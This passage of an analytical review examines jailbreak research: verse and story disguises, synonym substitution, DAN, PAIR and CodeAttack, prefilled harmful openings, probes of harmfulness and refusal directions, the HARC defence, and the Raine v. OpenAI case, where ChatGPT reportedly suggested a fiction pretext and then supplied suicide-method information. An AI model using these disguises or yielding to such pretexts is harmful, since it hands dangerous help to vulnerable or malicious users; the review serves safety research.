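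A more serious objection is that the stories already contained some of the harmful material that the models then restated. Suppose a reader sends the publisher's chatbot a homemade story in which the butler poisons the sherry, and asks for an analysis of the plot. If the chatbot replies that the butler poisoned the sherry, it has revealed nothing about the novel unless it adds something from the manuscript. Bisconti and colleagues count harmful instructions in the answer without separating what the model repeated from what it supplied. The 71.3% figure therefore doesn't measure how often attackers learned something new, though a well-behaved model should arguably refuse to repeat such material too.

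### Do smaller models refuse more verse?

GPT-5 gave two unsafe answers to the 20 poems, GPT-5 mini gave one and GPT-5 nano gave none. Bisconti and colleagues found that the poems often succeeded less against smaller models than against larger ones in the same family. They suggested that a small model may not interpret the metaphors well enough to identify the request, or may default to refusing when an input looks strange.

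Each GPT-5 model differs from the next by only one poem, which is far too little to establish a trend, but the models fall in the same order on the 1,200 conversions, with rates of 6.14%, 3.73% and 1.47%. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models, was also the most resistant to the conversions. The Gemini models differed in the same direction, but only slightly (66.73%, 65.79% and 64.77%).

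Other families don't follow the trend of smaller models doing better. The smaller gpt-oss model gave unsafe answers to 23.26% of the conversions and the larger one to 8.94%. Qwen3 32B did better than the larger Qwen3 Max on the handwritten poems but worse on the conversions. Bisconti and colleagues name Grok as a family that follows the trend, but Grok 4 Fast, presumably the smaller model, did slightly worse than Grok 4 in both tests.

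The study counts both refusals and harmless commentary on the poem's imagery as safe. GPT-5 nano may have refused because it recognised the danger, or it may have discussed the imagery because it had not understood the request, in which case a model that understood it might have answered despite having the same safety training. The published scores don't separate refusals from commentary, so they aren't good evidence that small models refuse more.

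With the tales, the overall trend across model sizes nearly vanished, with success rates of 71.8% for large models, 72.3% for medium ones and 66.4% for small ones. This fits the idea that small models had trouble understanding the verse. The tales were in ordinary prose and included explicit instructions for the analysis, so the models had less to decode. The rates in the GPT-5 family were now close together, at 43% for GPT-5, 35% for mini and 38% for nano.

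Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate of all 26 models, at 33%, compared with 47% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 56% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Poor comprehension can't easily explain this, so Haiku had presumably learned to refuse a wider range of requests, or to refuse more readily when unsure.

### How much of the effect comes from the verse?

The 62% figure is a weak basis for any claim about poetic form, because the study reports no success rate for prose versions of the 20 handwritten poems. The researchers also call these poems the "Top 20" in one caption, which suggests they chose them from a larger set. If they chose poems that had already worked on some of the models, the average would be too high.

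Each model's score on the poems is also imprecise, because with 20 poems and one attempt at each, a single answer moves the score by five points. If the true chance of a poem succeeding against a model were 10%, all 20 would still fail about 12% of the time (0.9^20), so the poems alone can't show that GPT-5 nano is safer than GPT-5. The overall average uses 500 answers and is much more precise, but it still depends on the same 20 poems.

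The 1,200 conversions avoid most of these problems, but their main weakness is that they may have changed more than the style. Bisconti and colleagues say they changed only the verse form and forbade any strengthening of the harmful content. Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) print the instruction for what appears to be the same set of conversions in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, a later paper from the same lab. The instruction also covered how to present the request and what sort of answer to seek. The poems in that set were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose. Some of the increase might therefore have appeared if DeepSeek R1 had written long, disguised requests in prose. A third version of each request, with the same disguise but no verse, would have shown how much.

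A smaller comparison in the same paper gives another reason for caution. The researchers hand-labelled Qwen3-14B's answers to 20 pairs of poems and prose requests on subjects similar to those of the original 20 poems. The model gave seven unsafe answers to the poems and six to the prose. The researchers don't say whether these were the original poems. Twenty pairs are too few to rule out a substantial effect, and on the full set of conversions the same model's rate rose from 10.44% to 46.92%. But if prose versions of the original 20 also succeeded nearly a third of the time, verse would account for well under 62 points.

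Ordinary rewording doesn't seem to increase harmful answers as much as verse does. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) put each of 370 harmful requests into five forms: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a Chinese-English mix, and an indirect question. They sent identical texts to five models from 2024 and 2025. A judge model from a different developer checked whether each answer contained usable harmful content. Its verdicts closely matched a human reader's on a sample of 185 answers (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level).

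No reworded form was consistently more dangerous than the original. Of 20 comparisons with the original, six were statistically significant, and most of those showed fewer unsafe answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which failed on all 20 poems, gave unsafe answers to 14.9% of the original requests and to between 6.5% and 14.3% of the reworded ones. Its rate on the verse conversions had been 66.73%. The two studies used different requests and judges, and Zhou and colleagues cut answers off at 256 tokens, which may have hidden some harmful endings. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that converting requests into verse did more than make the wording unfamiliar.

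Zhou and colleagues also show that testing only one wording understates the danger. Depending on the model, between 5.4% and 13.0% of the requests got a safe response in their original form but an unsafe one in at least one other form. To check whether chance could explain this, they sent each original request five times to two of the models, using the setting that makes output most predictable. None of the 370 requests went from a safe response to an unsafe one on either model. The poetry study has no comparable check, though chance could explain its main result only if random variation consistently produced more unsafe responses to verse.

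### Missing poems and mismatched figures

Outsiders can't check whether the poems changed only the style, because the lab has published just a harmless stand-in about baking a cake and says that releasing the real ones would be unsafe. The security writer Bruce Schneier disagreed in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, a post on Schneier on Security, and called for the data. The lab's concern is reasonable for poems about weapons, but the lab could give other laboratories private access, and it offered something similar for the tales. A commenter on Schneier's post pointed out that most of the study's authors belong to DEXAI, which sells services related to ethical AI. That interest makes an independent test more valuable, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

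The published text of the poetry study doesn't always match its tables:

| Subject | In the text | In the tables, or by calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Models above 70% on the handwritten poems | 13 | 12 |
| Claude models on those poems | 45% to 55% | 10% to 45% |
| Poem about an AI copying itself out | 60% | 76% |
| Poems about weapons and loss of control | 8 and 3 | 7 and 4 |
| Share of answers that people checked | 5% | about 1% (600 of 60,000) |

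The introduction also says that verse raised success rates by up to three times, but the abstract says up to 18 times. The larger figure fits Qwen3 Max, whose rate rose from 2.93% to 55.44%. These mistakes look like leftovers from earlier drafts. They don't affect the main results, since the models' individual scores average 62% for the poems and 43% for the conversions.

More troubling, the tales paper describes 71.3% as the average over all 40 tales, but its tables by subject, developer and model size give the same overall figure under captions that refer to the "top 10" prompts. If the 71.3% came from the ten most successful tales, it would greatly overstate how well the method usually works. The models' scores don't show which description is right. A model that answered 40 tales once each could score 87.5% or 90%, but not the 89% listed for Mistral Large, and with ten tales every score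 would be a multiple of 10%. Some answers must be missing, or the researchers ran some prompts more than once. The row for Claude Opus 4.1 also adds up to 90% instead of 100%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rate is 35% in the introduction but 33% in the table.

### Later models

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these two studies with newer ones. The closest thing to a replication is *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, April 2026). The researchers rewrote AILuminate requests in five literary and scholarly styles, one of them based on the tales, and tested 31 models. The study doesn't include verse, and it isn't independent because it comes from the same lab.

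Plain requests succeeded 3.84% of the time, and rewritten ones succeeded 55.14% of the time. Success rates for the rewritten requests ranged from 36.83% for the weakest style to 64.68% for the strongest. Anthropic's models again had the lowest rate on these requests, at 16.73%. The rate was around 42% for OpenAI's models and above 65% for models from several other developers.

These results make it unlikely that the earlier ones came from a few lucky poems or stories. They also suggest that poetry isn't uniquely effective, since several other unfamiliar styles worked about as well. But as with the tales, each prompt combined a new style with an analytical task, so the 51-point increase can't be credited to style alone. DeepSeek V3.2 again both rewrote the requests and served as one of the three judges.

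Neither this benchmark nor the poetry study tested verse on the leading models of late 2026. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were already fairly resistant to automatically generated verse in 2025, so 43% would be a poor estimate for their successors. The handwritten poems and the tales worked much more often against both companies' models, which suggests that carefully made prompts may have stayed effective for longer.

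### Would the answers help anyone?

An unsafe answer may still be useless to the person who asked for it. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published result in which translating requests into Scots Gaelic had succeeded 43% of the time on GPT-4, but got mostly empty or incoherent answers. The published example opened with what looked like dangerous instructions, but the full answers contained nothing a person could act on.

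To measure this, Souly and colleagues built a test of 313 requests and a judge that scores how much an answer helps:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, while "specific" and "convincing" range from 0 to 1. If the publisher's chatbot agrees to reveal the murderer but says only that it was someone with a grudge, it might score 0.25 for specific and 0.75 for convincing, or 0.5 overall. A judge that checked only for refusals would count the same answer as a complete success.

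The team compared nine automatic judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers. A judge that searched for refusal phrases overstated success by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. The new judge was off by 0.01 on average. When the team used it to score 37 jailbreaks on three models, most were much less effective than earlier papers had reported.

One reason was that jailbreaks can make a model perform worse. Souly and colleagues tried the same jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed its safety training. Dolphin had no refusals to overcome, but the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in other models tended to lower the quality of its answers. They also lowered GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions.

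The StrongREJECT score has a gap of its own, because a convincing answer can be wrong. If the chatbot names the cook with a detailed and plausible motive when the butler did it, it could get full marks. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless questions about mathematics or biology, jailbroke them, and checked whether the answers were correct. Their measure is

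jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ normal accuracy

Only questions that the jailbroken model answers count towards its accuracy. If a model normally solves 90% of the problems but solves only 45% of those it answers when jailbroken, the tax is 50%.

The loss of accuracy varied widely across the eight jailbreaks that Nikolić and colleagues tested. One attack, in which a second model kept rewriting the prompt, reduced accuracy in school mathematics by about 90%. Another, which filled the prompt with examples of a model complying, reduced accuracy very little. A jailbreak's success at getting an answer did not predict whether the answer was right. Souly and colleagues had rated the rewriting attack among the most effective they tested, probably because their judge gave high scores to answers that sounded right. The rewriting may also have damaged the questions themselves,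 although Nikolić and colleagues told the second model not to change them.

They found that larger models lost about as much ability as smaller ones. In the 2026 study mentioned earlier, Anthropic's researchers instead found that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost far more of its ability than Claude Opus 4.6. The attacks may explain part of the disagreement, because the 2026 study used fixed templates and codes, and a model that can decode these can recover the original question. The models in that study were also newer and much more capable.

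*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* is the better guide to current systems. With maximum thinking, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 beat a Sonnet 4.5 that had not been jailbroken on all five biology benchmarks. Models from Sonnet 4 upwards typically lost less than 10% of their accuracy to role-play or prompt injection attacks that didn't use a cipher. Losses were larger on tasks that needed more reasoning, averaging 21.8% on the benchmark with the most demanding reasoning and 12.0% on the one that relied mostly on recall. In a preliminary test on a longer task, a selection of jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals by an average of 40%.

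None of these studies included verse. A poem should be easier for a capable model to interpret than a cipher, so the model probably loses little accuracy. A small model that misreads the metaphors might confidently answer the wrong question. The biology benchmarks were also harmless multiple-choice tests, and picking the right option is easier than writing instructions that work.

Researchers could extend the poetry study in the same way, by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, turning those questions into verse and grading the replies. Because the poems would be harmless, the researchers could publish all of them.

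## What happens inside the model

When a model gives a harmful answer to a disguised request, it may have missed the harm, or registered it and answered anyway. These failures look the same from outside, but a model that misses the harm needs training on more disguises, while one that registers it needs training to act on that information. "Registers" here means only that the model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless requests, which does not show whether the model is aware of the harm.

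A model's text sometimes contains signs that it recognized a request as possibly harmful but answered anyway. The reasoning of OpenAI's o1 models often described a past-tense question as possibly harmful before the models answered it. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) found safety warnings in some of the harmful answers from models that take images as well as text. Most harmful answers contain no such sign, so researchers measure the activity inside models whose weights they can download.

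### Taking a poem apart

Sorokoletova and colleagues tried to find out which part of a poem gets past the safety training of Qwen3-14B. They wrote 30 requests in both prose and verse, then changed one poetic device at a time, such as alliteration, rhyme, metre or imagery. They removed devices from poems that had produced harmful answers and added them to prose that the model had refused. On average, a change altered the outcome about 16% of the time in either direction, and no single device was decisive. In one example, the poem still produced a harmful answer after several devices were removed, and the model refused only when almost none were left.

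Removing the rhyme turned 5 of 30 harmful answers towards refusal, and adding rhyme turned 7 of 30 refusals into harmful answers. The researchers attribute those seven to vocabulary, because they had replaced words that typically trigger refusals with synonyms to make the lines rhyme. A reader using couplets to ask the publisher's chatbot about the detective novel might write "the one to blame" instead of "the murderer" to rhyme with "name". If the chatbot then answered, the reason could be the missing word rather than the rhyme itself.

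To check this, Sorokoletova and colleagues moved the harmful terms from the prose into the poems. This changed the outcomes, while swapping fairly neutral words did not. It is the most direct evidence linking literary jailbreaks to synonym substitution, because some of the apparent effect of verse came from leaving out the harmful terms.

The evidence is still thin, because it covers only seven cases and the researchers give no figures for the vocabulary test. They also didn't test a control edit that left the poetic devices and the conspicuous words alone, so some of the 16% may be the ordinary sensitivity to wording that Zhou and colleagues measured. It is also impossible to change rhyme by itself, since new rhymes bring new sounds, rhythms and word order.

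Vocabulary is probably only part of the explanation. Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that unusual style and softened vocabulary work together. Zhou and colleagues found that ordinary paraphrases rarely made answers more harmful, which would fit this conclusion if the paraphrases kept most of the conspicuous words.

### Where the model's attention goes

Sorokoletova and colleagues then looked at attention, the weight a language model gives each earlier token as it produces a new one. They recorded these weights over the first 50 tokens of Qwen's answers to 2,397 prompts, roughly half of them in verse. They averaged the weights for each combination of three stages of the answer, four groups of layers and six types of word, including figurative language, harmful content and punctuation. This gave 72 numbers per prompt.

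Probes are simple classifiers, trained here on these numbers to test what information they contain. A probe could tell verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Probes were much less accurate at predicting whether the answer would be safe, at 67.3% for prose and 65.8% for verse. Always guessing "safe" would have been right for 53% of the poems.

Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that the model recognises the poetic form, but that this recognition is largely separate from whatever leads it to refuse. The 98.5% result is weaker evidence of recognition than it looks. The poems were much longer than the prose, and because attention weights add up to a fixed total, they are spread more thinly over a longer prompt. The researchers had also used three other language models to mark the figurative language in advance. A probe could exploit both facts even if the model had not registered genre at all.

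The model may have detected the harm despite the low accuracy for safety. The study covers one model, with its reasoning switched off, and looks only at attention, which controls how information moves between tokens. Information about the harm may be elsewhere in the model. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) examined eight models and found that their hidden activity separated jailbreak prompts from harmless ones well. This shows that attention isn't the only place to look, although separating those prompts is easier than predicting which jailbreaks will succeed.

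### A direction, in numbers

A model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers at every layer. To search these numbers for harm itself, researchers often calculate a direction from the difference between two averages. Suppose the publisher's chatbot used only two numbers, and its average was (5, 4) for questions that ask for the ending and (2, 0) for harmless questions. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8).

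To place a new question along the direction, we multiply the matching numbers and add the results. For a question whose activity is (4, 3), that gives

0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8

The same sum gives 6.2 for the average spoiler question and 1.2 for the average harmless one, so the new question looks more like a spoiler. If a rhymed version were (2, 1), its value would be 2.0, close to the harmless average. Lu and colleagues built the assistant axis the same way.

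A direction reflects every systematic difference between the two sets of examples. If all the spoiler questions were short and the harmless ones long, the direction would partly measure length. Researchers can therefore learn more by adding the direction to the model's activity while it generates an answer and checking whether the answer changes.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in internal activity that controls refusal in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. They compared each model's activity on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, measured at the markers that follow the user's message. This gave them many directions, from different layers and markers, and they chose the one that best controlled refusal. When they added it to the model's activity, the models refused harmless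 requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues also examined one nonsense string that worked as a jailbreak on their smallest model. Harmful requests scored high along the direction, both alone and when followed by a random string. With the jailbreak string, their scores fell to about the level of harmless requests. This suggests that the model missed the harm, but the researchers say they don't know what the direction represents. It could be refusal, harm, danger or something without a simple name.

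*Minionese* (2026) recounts later studies that found families of directions that can each control refusal, rather than a single one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each, though adding any of them had much the same effect. A single direction may therefore be useful for measuring refusal without being the whole mechanism.

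### Harm and refusal measured separately

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, measured the model's internal state at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the markers that follow it. Harmful requests that the model had wrongly accepted resembled other harmful requests at the first point, but resembled accepted requests at the second. Harmless requests that it had wrongly refused resembled other harmless requests at the first point and refused requests at the second. The first point therefore seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the second whether the model will refuse it.

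This gave the team two directions. Their cosine similarity in Llama 2 was only about 0.1, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so the team needed a test in which the two would have different effects.

Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a user's prompt could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. For a request to make a cake, it answered "No". When they added the harmfulness direction, the answer became "Certainly", but when they added the refusal direction instead, it generally stayed at "No". Apparently, only the harmfulness direction changed the model's assessment of whether the request was harmful.

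A reader commenting on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the team's post on the forum LessWrong, objected that "No" is an ordinary answer in this test and that a model that truly refused would decline to answer the question at all. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, and that it may work in a shallow way by making refusal words more likely. This weakens the idea that the refusal direction represents a decision to refuse, but it doesn't affect the evidence about harmfulness.

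For some jailbreaks, the harmfulness signal remained high while the refusal signal fell. Zhao and colleagues also used the harmfulness signal as a detector, and report that it was right 75% of the time on persuasion jailbreaks against Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safeguard classifier. If so, the persuasive wording usually hid the harm from the classifier but not from the model.

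By contrast, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that successful jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness signal in most of the models it tested. In *JailbreakLens* (2024), the jailbreak prompts looked safe in the early layers, but some looked harmful in the last ten or so.

### Three disguises and an attempted repair

Some of this disagreement may come from the choice of jailbreaks. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared three types on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B: the DAN persona; PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request; and CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task. They measured both signals at the end of the prompt and again over the first 32 tokens of the answer. The table shows the pattern for Llama in a late layer.

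| Input | Harmfulness, in the prompt | Refusal, in the prompt | Both signals, in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High | High |
| DAN | High | Low | High |
| PAIR | Low | High | High |
| CodeAttack | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Harmless request | Low | Low | Low |

On this evidence, the model detects the harm in a DAN prompt and answers anyway, but doesn't detect it in a reworded request until it has started answering. Chua and colleagues say these signals of harm come too late to change the course of the answer.

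This account doesn't easily explain PAIR, where the model complied even though the refusal signal was high before the answer began. Chua and colleagues elsewhere summarise successful attacks as suppressing the refusal direction, which doesn't match their own result for PAIR. Either a high refusal signal isn't enough to cause a refusal, or the direction measures something slightly different for rewritten requests.

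The high signals during the answer could also simply reflect its dangerous subject. The researchers calculated the harmfulness direction for answers by comparing harmful text with harmless text. Any model that processes text about a dangerous subject will have activity related to that subject, whether or not it represents the answer as something it shouldn't be writing.

HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, is the training method that Chua and colleagues built on these measurements. For a harmful prompt, one part of the training penalty is

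max(0, m − harm signal) + max(0, m − refusal signal)

Here m is the level that each signal should reach on harmful prompts. If m were 0.5, the harm signal 0.6 and the refusal signal 0.1, the penalty would be 0 + 0.4, and training would push the refusal signal up. For harmless prompts, the penalty pushes both signals down. A similar penalty applies to the answer. Other terms teach explicit refusals and keep the model's answers to harmless requests close to what they were before training. The model learns to raise or lower the two signals together because every example requires both to be high or both to be low, although no term in the formula links them directly.

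Chua and colleagues tested the result on 100 harmful requests, using four attacks. PAP is the persuasion method of Zeng and colleagues, and DeepInception uses nested fiction. The table gives attack success rates before and after HARC.

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 47.0% → 6.0% | 74.8% → 14.0% |
| PAP | 65.5% → 1.0% | 72.8% → 4.0% |
| DeepInception | 24.5% → 1.0% | 63.7% → 1.0% |
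| CodeAttack | 35.0% → 29.0% | 41.7% → 34.0% |
| Average | 43.0% → 9.2% | 63.2% → 13.3% |

The models also refused fewer questions on XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound alarming. Llama's refusal rate fell from 10.9% to 3.5%, and Qwen's from 9.1% to 2.6%. On a second test of over-refusal, Llama's rate rose from 7.4% to 8.1%.

Ordinary refusal training on the same data lowered Llama's rate for PAIR to 4.7% and for PAP to 3.7%, about as well as HARC. HARC's results therefore don't establish that the models already represented the harm and only lacked its connection to refusal. The main drawback of the ordinary training was over-refusal, which rose to 23.9% on XSTest. HARC over-refused less, but this could be partly because it included a term that preserves answers to harmless requests, which the ordinary training didn't have. On Qwen, HARC was clearly better at both resisting attacks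 and avoiding over-refusal.

The weak result for CodeAttack fits the measurements better. Chua and colleagues explain that HARC strengthens an existing signal, and a CodeAttack prompt produces hardly any of that signal. They didn't test adaptive attacks designed around HARC, so the low figures for the other three may not hold against an attacker who knows how it works.

### Harmfulness or familiar phrasing?

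All these results depend on the harmfulness signal actually measuring harmfulness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) give good reason to check this. They trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts in seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the same datasets. On harmful requests from two other datasets, they labelled most requests harmless, and their accuracy fell to between 0% and 43.4%.

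Next, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content but keep the sentence structure, so that a question about making a weapon became one about making bread. The probes still classified most of these questions as harmful, and their accuracy was only 8% to 37%. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless questions, accuracy rose to between 82.7% and 100%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of safe questions that contained alarming words. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets.

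So the probes had mostly learned how dangerous requests tend to be phrased. The models may still have had a better representation of harm, since a probe uses whichever difference in its training data is easiest to find. But it is risky to say that a model "knows" something when a probe is the only evidence.

The objection has some force for the HARC measurements. A DAN prompt usually contains the harmful question in plain words after the persona description, while PAIR rewrites the question and CodeAttack breaks it up. A measure that responded only to familiar wording would also be high for DAN and low for the other two. The pattern in the prompt alone therefore can't show whether the models assessed the harm correctly for DAN and missed it for the others.

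Zhao and colleagues' cake test is harder to dismiss, because a direction that captured only phrasing would be unlikely to change a model's answer about whether a cake could cause harm. The test shows that the direction can affect such a judgement, but not that its value is accurate for every disguise.

### The first few words of an answer

A model could also detect that a request is harmful and still answer it because safety training changed only the beginning of its replies. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow safety alignment. Llama 2 7B Chat began its reply to 96.1% of 330 harmful requests with one of two stock apologies or refusals. When the researchers started the base model's replies with a similar opening, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the opening.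 The base model had received no safety training, but it had already learned from ordinary text that people rarely help after refusing.

To locate the effect of safety training, Qi and colleagues compared the chat and base models token by token along harmful answers. At each position they calculated the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

divergence = sum of p × ln(p ÷ q)

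Here p is the chat model's probability for a possible next token and q is the base model's. Suppose there were only two possible openings, and the chat model gave the refusal a probability of 90% while the base model gave it 10%. The divergence would be 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If the two models agreed, the divergence would be zero. In both families tested, Llama and Gemma, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

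This matters because a model can have a low probability of giving a harmful answer for two quite different reasons. The probability is

chance of a harmful opening × chance of continuing after that opening

The chance that a model gives a harmful answer is the chance that it produces the opening multiplied by the chance that it then produces the rest. If these are 1% and 90%, the total is 0.9%, which looks safe. But once something has produced the opening, the chance of the rest is 90%. When Qi and colleagues started Llama's reply with five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the figure was 57.0%.

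They suggest that the usual training examples leave this gap, since people hardly ever write a reply that starts helping with something harmful and then refuses. The team therefore created 256 such examples and trained Llama further on them, along with ordinary conversations. The two figures fell to 2.8% and 4.5%, and the success rate of nonsense strings on the same 330 requests fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. The model's score for general helpfulness dropped slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

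Qi and colleagues' experiments didn't include stories, but their finding suggests how a story could get past a model's safeguards. If the publisher's chatbot plays the detective at a grandchild's bedside, it would naturally open with something like "It was a foggy night, my dear". A stock refusal would be out of character. If the safety training did little more than make stock refusals likely, it would not stop the chatbot from naming the murderer later in the story.

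Two later papers explain why training has this effect. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that early tokens receive stronger training signals, partly because they influence everything that follows. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a proof that, under its assumptions, each training step barely changes the later positions, so the next step barely changes them either.

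Safeguards don't have to be shallow, however. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between the 20th and 100th tokens. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, and reports that they differ greatly from the base model throughout their answers to harmful requests. *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead has the model assess the conversation and commit to a decision before it replies.

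### Does reasoning give the model a second chance?

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found that four open reasoning models rarely used their thinking to catch what they had missed at first. A probe on a model's activity at the first reasoning token predicted, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, whether the model would finally refuse or comply. Guessing gives 50%. The word at that position was almost useless for prediction, so the information was in the model's activity.

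The researchers then cut the reasoning off at various points and generated eight answers from each. After the first 20% of the reasoning, the eight answers nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. The written reasoning sometimes switched between arguments for refusing and for complying, but in about 74% of those switches the outcome was already practically fixed. Turning reasoning on changed the majority outcome for at most 30% of prompts. No model improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

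An outcome that is predictable early isn't necessarily a mistake, since many requests are easy to classify. The four models were also small by current standards, the largest having about 20 billion parameters. But these results make it less likely that more processing will generally enable a model to detect a disguised request.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes a failure in which models appear to recognize the harm and answer anyway. In several reasoning models with incomplete safety training, a probe detected a strong refusal signal during the reasoning, but the signal dropped sharply at the tokens that mark the end of the reasoning. By contrast, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found a signal that strengthened over the course of ordinary answers. It inserted the markers that normally open an assistant's turn into unfinished answers, and the model's activity at those markers separated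 harmful from harmless text better the further the answer had gone.

A model may work out a hidden harmful aim and still not refuse. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-training methods on a small reasoning model. Both worked perfectly when a long text stated the harmful aim outright, but they were less reliable when the model had to piece it together from fragments. The refusal rate for harmless prompts rose from 1.6% to 41.2% with one method and 36.4% with the other.

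### Which answer fits which disguise

The evidence favours the view that the model detects the harm in persona prompts and answers anyway. The harmful question usually remains in plain words, and the harmfulness signal stays high while the refusal signal falls. With synonyms, verse and code, the model more probably fails to detect some of the harm at first. Removing conspicuous words changed the outcome in the poetry experiment, and both PAIR and CodeAttack lowered the harmfulness signal. Persuasion falls between these cases, since Zhao and colleagues' detector still caught three quarters of the persuasion prompts. These conclusions are tentative because most of the measurements come from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and from directions that may partly measure phrasing.

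A better experiment would use four versions of each request, with a harmful and a harmless version in both prose and verse. Researchers would calculate the harmfulness direction from equal amounts of prose and verse in the harmful and harmless groups, so that it couldn't just reflect style. They would then test it on datasets not used to calculate it and on harmless questions phrased like harmful ones, as Wang and colleagues did.

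Researchers could then use a direction that passed to test the poems that had produced harmful answers. If the model had failed to detect the harm, the signal at the end of the poem would be lower than for the prose version, and raising it to the prose level should restore the refusal. If the model had detected the harm, the signal would already be about as high as for the prose, and only a push along the refusal direction should restore the refusal. Researchers could apply the same pushes to harmless poems as a control, because an intervention that makes the model refuse every poem would not explain why the harmful ones got answers. Asking the model whether the poem is harmful would be a poor substitute, since the question itself might prompt an assessment that the model would not otherwise have made.

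## When the stated purpose is false: fiction and security testing as cover

Researchers who test jailbreaks know that the request inside a story is harmful because they put it there, but a company running a chatbot doesn't know its users' intentions. Many people who mention a novel are writing one, and many who mention a security test have permission to run it. In two cases from 2025, such claims were false. A teenager who later died by suicide told ChatGPT that he was building a fictional character, and a state-sponsored group told Claude that it was doing defensive security testing.

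### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, discussed methods of suicide with their son, validated his plans and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Their claims, which no jury has yet heard, include defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death.

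Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. According to his parents, he asked it a general question about suicide methods in March 2025. ChatGPT answered, then offered to help with character psychology or realism if he was asking for writing or world-building, and said it was also there for him if his reasons were personal. When he asked something more specific, it at first resisted and gave crisis resources. He replied that he was building a character, and ChatGPT thanked him for clarifying and gave the information.

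In this account, the chatbot suggested the pretext and the user adopted it. The parents' lawyers argue that ChatGPT taught Raine how to get round its safeguards, and that its offer showed it had recognised he was probably asking for himself. The order of the messages supports the first argument, provided the quoted excerpts leave out nothing important. The offer alone is weaker support for the second, because it allowed for the possibility that he was not asking for himself. But Raine had already told ChatGPT that month that he often fantasised about killing himself and had made preparations, so it had much more evidence than the wording of one question.

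Asking about someone's purpose can be sensible, but ChatGPT also indicated which answer would get him further. If the publisher's chatbot told readers that it could discuss the murderer only with reviewers, many readers would soon claim to be reviewers.

The pretext explains only a small part of what the parents allege. In most of the exchanges they quote, including those on the last night, Raine didn't claim to be writing anything, and ChatGPT told him that it knew what he was asking. The parents put more weight on GPT-4o's agreeable manner, its memory of earlier chats and the length of the conversations, which by March took up nearly four hours a day. They also say that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that nothing ended a conversation. If so, the system often detected the danger, and the failure was in the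 response. But it gave the final photograph he uploaded a self-harm score of 0%.

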